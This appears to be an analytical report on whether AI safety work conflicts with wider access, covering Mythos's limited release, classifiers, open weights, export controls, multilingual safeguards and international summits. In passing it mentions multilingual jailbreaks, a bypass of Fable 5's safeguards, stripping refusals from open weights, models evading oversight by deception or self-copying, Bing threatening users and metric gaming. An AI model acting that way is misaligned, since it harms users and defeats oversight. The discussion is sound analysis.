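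Foundations have continued to fund work on AI's social effects, though funding for catastrophic risk has grown much faster. The widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that one has displaced the other. That depends on how Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, would otherwise have spent its money. If it would have bought malaria nets, its safety grants haven't reduced funding for groups that work on AI's social effects, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

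Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the argument was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy, since the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts while mostly refusing to work together.

### Do social concerns drain effort from catastrophic risk?

There has been less study of the reverse claim, that attention to other concerns takes away from existential risk. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht opposes turning AI safety into a popular movement. He fears that it would become an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, and that any law that eventually passed would leave out existential risk. Child safety and limits on data centres attract popular support, but legislators could satisfy those supporters without requiring any tests for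 dangerous capabilities.

Some people in the safety field argue that halting the development of superintelligence would also give society time to deal with lesser harms, whereas fixing those harms one by one makes it easier for companies to carry on. This is a reason to expect attention to lesser harms to take more away from concern about superintelligence than the reverse. But a halt wouldn't help an applicant whom an existing hiring tool rejects because of her race.

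Both sides can use California as an example. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians haven't neglected present harms. Someone worried that present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risks could reply that only the bills on present harms became law.

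Newsom's reasons only partly fit the mirror claim. He said the bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models, but also that it could burden California's companies and hold back innovation. The second objection would have applied even if nobody had campaigned about deepfakes. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk, so the earlier bills hadn't used up the state's willingness to act.

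Research output gives little support either to the reverse claim, that attention to present harms takes away from safety. Safety's share of conference papers rose sharply while the share of ethics papers stayed fairly steady. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested the claim on public opinion, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. Their article reports how extinction headlines affected concern about present harms, but not how reading about present harms affected concern about extinction. The data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison.

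### Do nearer harms win support for safety policy?

People who deny that attention to other concerns takes away from catastrophic risk often argue that campaigners on catastrophic risk need support from more popular causes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would pass laws on AI one way or another, and that whichever groups had organised would shape them. On this view, a law is more likely to address existential risk if campaigners on the issue join a coalition than if they act alone.

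Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages might recruit such a coalition. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, using three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

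This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with such a statement is easy, though, and many of those who did may care more about their jobs.

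Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The authors say openly that they want to mobilise people. Their interest doesn't make the results wrong, and an organisation planning a campaign has good reason to find out which messages work. But the study used only three messages per theme, so one badly written message can lower the average for a whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a line about AI as a "good therapist" lowered the average significantly.

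The test also measured what people found compelling, not what they did afterwards. In separate focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't check whether support for one cause carries over to another. Suppose a mother signs a petition because she fears a chatbot will harm her son, and her representative votes for age limits on chatbots. She may then also support tests for dangerous capabilities, or she may feel the problem is solved. McCoy expects something like the first response, and Leicht fears the second.

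The results offer even less support for emphasising equity in safety campaigns. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality as the least persuasive, although those aged 25 to 34 responded to them most strongly. None of the six themes was access or discrimination. The "nearer harms" were mostly about jobs and children, so a campaign that focused on them could ignore Kazakh speakers as much as a campaign about extinction would.

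### Shared causes

People who argue that the concerns reinforce each other usually point to shared causes. Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, denied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the statement distracted from present harms. They thought extinction risk and present harms came from the same failures.

Developers can't reliably make a system do what they intend, and this can cause both equity and alignment problems. A health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Similarly, an imaginary cleaning robot that disables its own vision to avoid detecting messes does well on its measure without cleaning anything.

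Competition is another shared cause. Brauner and Chan say that Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. A company under the same pressure might one day release something far more dangerous. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more public funding for research outside the companies.

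Some of these measures help more with one problem than with the other. The Dutch tax authority used AI-based risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Such a system needs little computing power, so a government that monitored only the largest data centres would not have noticed it, though an audit might have caught it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data could do little about existential risk.

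People may also attend to one concern and overlook the other, even when both have the same causes. A legislator could worry about extinction, pass a law that covers only the largest models, and never think about tax software. The best direct evidence that concern about one raises concern about the other is the February experiment, in which extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller in June and no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

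### Where crowding out remains untested

The only experiments on whether one concern crowds out the other have measured public opinion, and their published results cover the effect in only one direction. Researchers have also counted news stories, searches, papers and grants, but these counts don't show how much attention one concern would have received without the other. No one has run a comparable test of whether the two concerns compete for legislators' time, regulators' expertise, researchers' careers or companies' staff.

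Whether AI safety draws people away from careers in access and equity would be among the easier questions to study. Many safety fellowships reject nearly all their applicants, so a fellowship could compare the people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If many of the rejected applicants went on to study discrimination or language access, the fellowship would be drawing people away from that work. If they mostly went on to write ordinary software, it would be drawing away very few.

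Companies are harder to study because they rarely explain how they divide their staff. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that regulation, commercial interest and how easily a harm can be identified largely determine which risks companies work on, though it leaves the effect of these factors to future research. These factors may explain why several companies cut teams dealing with present harms in 2023, although the cuts look like a result of attention to extinction. If so, a law against discriminatory hiring tools would protect those teams better than less talk of extinction would.

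## Where safety measures and wider access conflict, and where they help each other

Researchers can't easily observe whether concern about one danger crowds out concern about another, but some safety measures clearly reduce access. A company that withholds a dangerous model also keeps it from people who would have used it well. The best-documented case is Mythos, a series of models that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began to release in 2026.

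### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

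Many of those left out asked to join. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reported that the first list contained no Indian company. The industry body Nasscom asked Anthropic to include some because Indian firms' software supports systems around the world. Three payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted access to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). McLeod's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* (2026) reported that Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, also formally applied.

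In the United States, an opinion article in American Banker also complained that roughly 50 organisations, however large, came nowhere near representing the financial system. Even one of the partners wrote, in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, that the best AI security tools must not stay with "the few with the cash and the headcount".

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations that met its security requirements and for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a *Financial Times* list of countries that now included India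 but none in Africa or Latin America, though the list may have been incomplete.

Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with 200 places, but it tends to exclude small countries. A bank with two million customers can't put 100 million people at risk, even if its failure would ruin its country's economy.

Such a bank still gains something from the programme. If it runs on Linux and a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the bank gets the fix. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine the payment software the bank wrote for itself, which is the kind of software the Indian companies wanted to test.

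Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, not just 200 organisations, would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also wrote that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Limited release was meant to give defenders a head start, but a bank benefits less if it spends that time waiting for permission.

### Giving people the result without the model

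Anthropic later widened access by releasing one model in two forms on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that block risky requests, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of defenders and had some of those safeguards removed.

The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The rate can differ widely between users. Someone who wants recipes will hardly ever be refused, but someone who maintains a rural clinic's computers may be refused every week.

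Stricter classifiers block more misuse, but they also block more harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A loose classifier blocks 90 of these and 1% of the harmless requests, while a strict one blocks 99 of them and 5% of the harmless requests. The strict classifier blocks nine more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 4,400 for each extra harmful request. It is worth using if the nine would have led to attacks on hospitals, but not if they were pranks.

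Outside the risky fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the latest pair of models, which also differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research, the restricted-access model scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%.

In August Anthropic tried a different approach. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user direct the model. A water company, for example, can instead use a product that runs Mythos in the background and returns a list of suggested security fixes, without letting staff ask the model for an attack. Anthropic opened one such product to its enterprise customers and promised $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software. Securing that software also benefits people who will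 never pay for an AI model.

Since October people have also been able to apply for fuller access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets individuals, such as volunteer software maintainers, apply for the lowest of three tiers if they have a government ID and a paid subscription. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. For the middle tier, a testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with security certificates, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together.

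These checks are much fairer than a private list because anyone can read them and try to meet them. They still favour firms in countries where testers can easily get certificates. The price of using Mythos has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the pieces a model splits text into).

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and no company or government can take it away. A ministry of health could train such a model further in Kazakh and keep patients' records on its own machines. The largest models need many expensive chips, so most people use them through hosting companies, but competition between them tends to keep the price low.

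The permanence of published weights is also their main danger. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once. A developer that has published the weights can release a better version, but it can't delete the old copies. Users can also retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

A developer can respond by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model.

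Removing the material was therefore worth doing, but Kimi remained a capable hacking tool. Much of its hacking skill probably comes from a general ability to understand and write software, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model useless to programmers. Any capability the removal does take away from attackers is also lost to defenders who rely on Kimi.

Kimi's weights became public in November. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public. A lag this short helps people who can't get a closed model, but it leaves defenders less time to prepare. If a hospital needs four months to repair its software and downloadable models catch up in three, attackers have a month to use them against it. Raschka used general benchmarks and compared Kimi with models sold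 to the public, so the lag behind Mythos in hacking may be longer.

Attackers already use downloadable models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. This counts against open models, but it also shows that criminals can get access to models kept on a company's servers. The warning doesn't show how many of the attacks each route made possible.

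The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Large companies have security staff, but a village clinic may have none. Giving small organisations better defensive tools would widen access and reduce the harm that open models can do.

The harm a published model adds depends on what attackers could have done without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm the marginal risk, and finds too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk can also change quickly. Publishing a model slightly better than one already on thousands of computers adds little danger, but publishing the first model that can reliably break into a power grid could add a great deal, and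 nobody could undo the release.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict access by nationality or country. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

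The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including a downloadable one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also said that the government's testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which refuses more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

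Access to Mythos 5 was restored more selectively. In late June the government cleared it for more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, had kept the older preview after the order. Anthropic had also offered access to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but on July 1 the European Commission confirmed that the agency still had no working access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months late and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos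 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order excluded a Kenyan who defends a hospital as well as foreign criminals, and it wasn't aimed at American criminals. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that the government had wanted to fix a safety problem and used export law because no better legal tool was immediately available. A crude measure can be right when the danger is great and there is no time to design a better one, but the government published no evidence that the order had prevented any harm.

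The order also did nothing about models from other countries. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. For about two and a half weeks, foreigners who wanted a model with similar abilities had a reason to use one that the American government couldn't influence and that might have weaker safeguards.

Chip controls work differently, because they mainly limit who can build advanced models or run them on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration proposed limits for most of the world. According to a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the proposal exempted 18 close allies and partners. Most other countries could buy about 50,000 advanced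 chips each without a special agreement. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the limit.

The rule would have made little difference to a university that wanted 64 chips to improve a model's Swahili, but a government that wanted its own frontier model would have needed US government approval. The rule would therefore have done more to keep control of AI where it already was than to stop people from using it. People who worry about concentrated power see that as a danger in itself. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

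The safety argument for chip controls is stronger than the one for the June order. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, so a government can plausibly keep track of them, and a smaller group of developers might find it easier to agree to slow down. But once anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, chip controls can only limit how many copies people run.

### Weaker safeguards in other languages

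Limited release and export controls restrict access for the sake of safety. Researchers may be able to improve both safety and access by working on less common languages, because AI safeguards are often less reliable in those languages.

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on example requests and good responses, mostly in English. This training partly carries over to other languages, but less reliably to those in which the model has seen little text. Testers also work mostly in English, so they are less likely to notice failures in other languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that when users simply asked a harmful question in their own language, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in languages with little data as in those with plenty. The ratio may have changed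 in newer models, but the UN's scientific panel described the same pattern in 2026.

Safety research has been slow to cover languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even widely spoken languages with plenty of text received little attention. Papers that included another language rarely studied it by itself, and many papers on English didn't state which language they had tested.

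Singapore's AI safety institute has since led Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom in testing two downloadable models. The participants described the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards.

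The strength of the safeguards varied with language and type of harm. A model could protect French speakers well against one danger and Telugu speakers poorly against another, and a single safety score would not show this. Two models are too few to show how large the gap is across the industry, and neither was among the most advanced.

The joint exercise also exposed a problem with the tests. Developers often use a second language model to rate whether an answer is harmful, because people can't read millions of answers. The model's ratings didn't always match those of human reviewers, and its reliability varied.

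Suppose that 4% of a model's answers to dangerous questions are harmful in English and 8% in Telugu. If an automated judge catches every harmful answer in English but only half of those in Telugu, it will report 4% for both. The developer will think Telugu speakers are as safe as English speakers when they face twice the risk. A reviewer fluent in Telugu could find the missed harmful answers by reading a few hundred responses, so some of the most useful work in this area is fairly cheap.

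Translated English tests miss local forms of misuse, such as mobile-payment fraud, so people with local knowledge also need to write new questions. A stricter filter that handles Kiswahili poorly may refuse harmless questions about medicine and still miss dangerous ones.

People concerned only with catastrophe also have a reason to care about safeguards that are weak in some languages. If a model helps someone plan an attack because of such a weakness, the victims may speak any language.

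### Who chooses the model's values

Safeguards also depend on someone's judgement about what a model should refuse, and in most companies a few employees make that judgement for users worldwide. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write a model's rules, in one of the few experiments that have used public opinion to train a model.

The participants submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the proposals that were popular with each of the main opinion groups, removed duplicates, and turned the rest into a "constitution", a list of principles for the model. Anthropic then trained the model to revise its own answers to fit the principles, and to prefer whichever of two answers fitted them better.

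About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective information. It also wanted answers to be accessible to people with disabilities, a principle with no close match in the staff's version.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on a constitution written by the public was less biased than one trained on the company's version on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. People rated the two models equally helpful and harmless. On contentious subjects, the first model tended to recast the question in a positive way where the other refused to answer.

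The organisers left out proposals that divided the groups, such as those on whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty. Rules that matter mainly to a minority could also be left out, even if no one opposed them. If 95% of participants speak English at home, a rule protecting speakers of other languages may attract too little interest to be included.

The experiment is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Asking the public can help decide what a model should aim for, but it doesn't make the model more likely to pursue that aim when nobody is checking.

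### A test for a project

A researcher can compare a proposed project with what would probably happen without it. Would the project make serious harm from AI less likely? Would it let people use helpful AI who otherwise couldn't?

| Project | Risk of serious harm | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and repair a model's safeguards in Telugu | Lower | Better, if the model also stops refusing harmless questions | Often improves both |
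| Give small clinics automatic software repairs | Lower | Better | Improves both |
| Make a classifier stricter | Lower | Worse | Trades access for safety |
| Publish the weights of the strongest hacking model | Higher | Better | Trades safety for access |
| Look for hidden goals inside a model | Lower | Little change | Affects safety only |
| Make mobile data cheaper | Little change | Better | Affects access only |

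Whether safety and access conflict depends on what a project is compared with. Giving clinics Mythos's repairs improves both if the clinics would otherwise get nothing from the model, but reduces access for the sake of safety if they could otherwise use it freely. A company can make almost any restriction look generous by comparing it with a complete ban, so the researcher should compare a project with what the company would really do otherwise.

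A project may be worthwhile even if it trades some safety for access, or some access for safety. The researcher should estimate how much of each it would gain and lose, then look for a narrower measure that would keep most of the safety. For instance, checking the identity of people who want a dangerous tool excludes far fewer honest users than barring every foreigner. Sometimes there is no narrower measure, as with open model weights, which nobody has found a way to withdraw after publication.

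A researcher shouldn't prefer a project simply because it improves both safety and access. Finding a hidden goal in a widely used model could prevent far more harm than testing safeguards in one more language, even though it does nothing for access. But if she were choosing between two alignment projects of similar value, one in English and one in Telugu, the Telugu project would usually be the better choice, because fewer people are likely to be working on it already.

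## What happened when governments changed the scope of AI safety

A government can change the scope of many people's work at once by setting the agenda of a summit or the remit of an institute. Governments have done this several times since 2023. They added access and development to a series of international meetings that had initially focused on the most dangerous AI models. Later, Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their national institutes.

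An American election and the arrival of much more capable models coincided with these changes, so the effect of changing the scope is hard to isolate. But the texts governments published show what happened to their commitments on catastrophic risk as the agenda grew.

### Bletchley and Seoul

According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), Britain called the first summit in November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. The governments agreed to study frontier risks together and to develop their own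 policies, but set no limits on what companies could build.

Although this summit's scope was mostly narrow, the governments also called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity. They attached no money or deadline to that help.

For the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea added talks on sharing AI's benefits equally, according to *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (UK government). In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". If a wider agenda were enough to weaken safety commitments, those commitments should have weakened in Seoul.

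Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their two examples of severe risk were a model helping a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

A threshold makes a general worry testable. Suppose governments agreed that a model is too dangerous if it lets biology students make a known pathogen that they couldn't make with textbooks and a search engine. Testers could compare students who have the model with students who don't, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. If the students with the model did much better, the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

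Sixteen companies also promised to publish thresholds for severe risk. According to the British government's press release, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds. One of the sixteen, Cohere, later included discrimination in its policy, so its promise about severe risk didn't stop it from dealing with social harms as well.

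On access, the ministers agreed that people should share AI's benefits equitably. They promised to support AI education and joint research with developing countries, again without naming any sums.

### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers in Seoul hoped to prepare proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The statement from that summit, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, contains no thresholds. The 58 countries and two regional bodies that signed it commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity but didn't mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe.

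The first priority on their list was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. Founding members launched a platform to support AI in the public interest by helping with data, computing power and training. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says the French organisers wanted to demystify AI in "a shift from science fiction to reality".

India went further at the February 2026 summit, which *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) called the first of the series in the Global South. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) covers affordable access, skills, science and energy, and doesn't contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". The closest it comes to a safety commitment is a passage in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

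The commitments on access are hardly stronger. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text, and the governments mostly "take note" of charters and platforms that others may use. The declaration doesn't oblige any government to help a farmer who lacks a usable model. Leaving out catastrophic risk therefore didn't secure firm promises on access.

### Geneva and Bridgetown

In July 2026 the discussion moved to the United Nations, where developing countries have far more seats. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That was almost six times as many as had signed at Bletchley. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of the 163 countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

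The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People who choose to write to the UN aren't a representative sample, but the split suggests that much of the demand for a development agenda came from governments.

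The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, rather than a declaration for governments to sign. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Catastrophic risk isn't on the list, although Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio had warned just before the meeting that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

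The co-chairs usefully distinguished access from capacity. A country has access if its people can use a foreign company's chatbot, and capacity if it can also build or adapt models, test them and decide on rules for them.

This distinction mattered at the next meeting, a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't apply it alone. Participants also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control.

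The same summit also produced proposals on access. Its call to action is for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic amount of computing power.

The Bridgetown summit had no negotiated outcome, so these were requests rather than obligations. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that even the proposed framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

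*古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country can't protect its people from systems it can't understand or regulate. Gill gave the example that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If an AI agent breaks into a bank in a country without such a team, nobody may work out what happened before the agent breaks into the next one.

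Mottley also wanted small states to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. A government could make that a condition of sale for a model that runs on the company's servers. A cutoff wouldn't work for a model that attackers have already downloaded, and it could disable hospitals that rely on the service.

### Two complaints about the summits

Many safety researchers thought Paris had wasted the progress made in Seoul. Bengio said the summit had missed a chance to take the risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and wanted future talks to pay more attention to security risks. Their best evidence is that ministers had committed to setting thresholds by the Paris summit, but the governments that met there didn't mention them.

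The lost time may have been harmful, because the length of tasks that AI models could complete grew rapidly between Paris and Bridgetown. By Bridgetown, governments were discussing common approaches to testing models that could do far more than those ministers had in mind in Seoul.

Governments in the Global South had a different complaint. Rein Tammsaar, one of the Geneva co-chairs, said developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. They also had little say in the early meetings. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and none of the ten was in Africa or Latin America.

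Just before Geneva, two coalitions of campaigners from the Global South argued in their *Joint statement* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) that a few American and Chinese companies control AI while poorer countries supply cheap labour, minerals, land and water. Beyond a place on the agenda, they called for publicly owned computing power and for companies to be held accountable for abuses. They also wanted to apply a principle from climate agreements, under which every country shares responsibility but those that have contributed most to the problem do more.

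Even after the Paris and New Delhi summits, where access had been a main theme, the coalitions complained that "many summits and conversations" had failed to tackle these issues. Wider use of AI evidently wasn't their main demand, since it could leave the same companies in control. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, similarly ask in *Governments must act now* for AI safety to include social, political and economic effects.

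The weak agreement in New Delhi did little for these coalitions, and a stronger agreement on thresholds would not have helped them much either. Safety researchers and campaigners for the Global South can both fairly complain that governments preferred unenforceable promises.

### Was the wider agenda to blame?

If adding access to a meeting's agenda reduces attention to catastrophe, the meetings with the widest agendas should have done the least to address it. The table compares what each meeting added.

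| Meeting | Was access a main theme? | New step on catastrophic risk | New step on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | No | Joint recognition of the danger | None of substance |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | Plan for thresholds, and company promises | Promises on education and research |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | None | Public-interest AI platform |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | None | Voluntary charters and platforms |
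| Geneva, 2026 | Yes | None in the areas of agreement | Call for investment in capacity |
| Bridgetown, 2026 | Yes | Call for a risk framework within a year | Proposal for shared computing power |

Paris, New Delhi and Geneva fit the claim, but Seoul and Bridgetown don't, because both made access a main theme and still took new steps on dangerous models. So a wide agenda alone can't explain the weak results in Paris.

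Politics explains the outcome of the Paris summit better than its agenda does. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned them against excessive regulation. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, would have been unlikely to accept a plan for shared thresholds, whatever else was on the agenda.

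Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. Britain thought the text did too little on national security and was unclear about global governance. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which focuses even more on access, so a broad agenda doesn't by itself keep the United States away. The New Delhi text mentioned no risks and imposed no duties, which gave the United States much less to object to.

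Host countries also had commercial reasons to avoid discussing limits on AI. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Nolan's headline mentions both the New Delhi declaration and a "$200 billion boost" for India. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The executives had an opportunity to influence governments there, but their presence doesn't show what they asked for.

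Other decisions suggest a general retreat from regulation rather than a shift from catastrophic risk to social harm. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. These rules cover uses such as hiring and credit, where discrimination is one of the main dangers, so delaying them would have been surprising if concern about social harms had been growing at the expense of safety.

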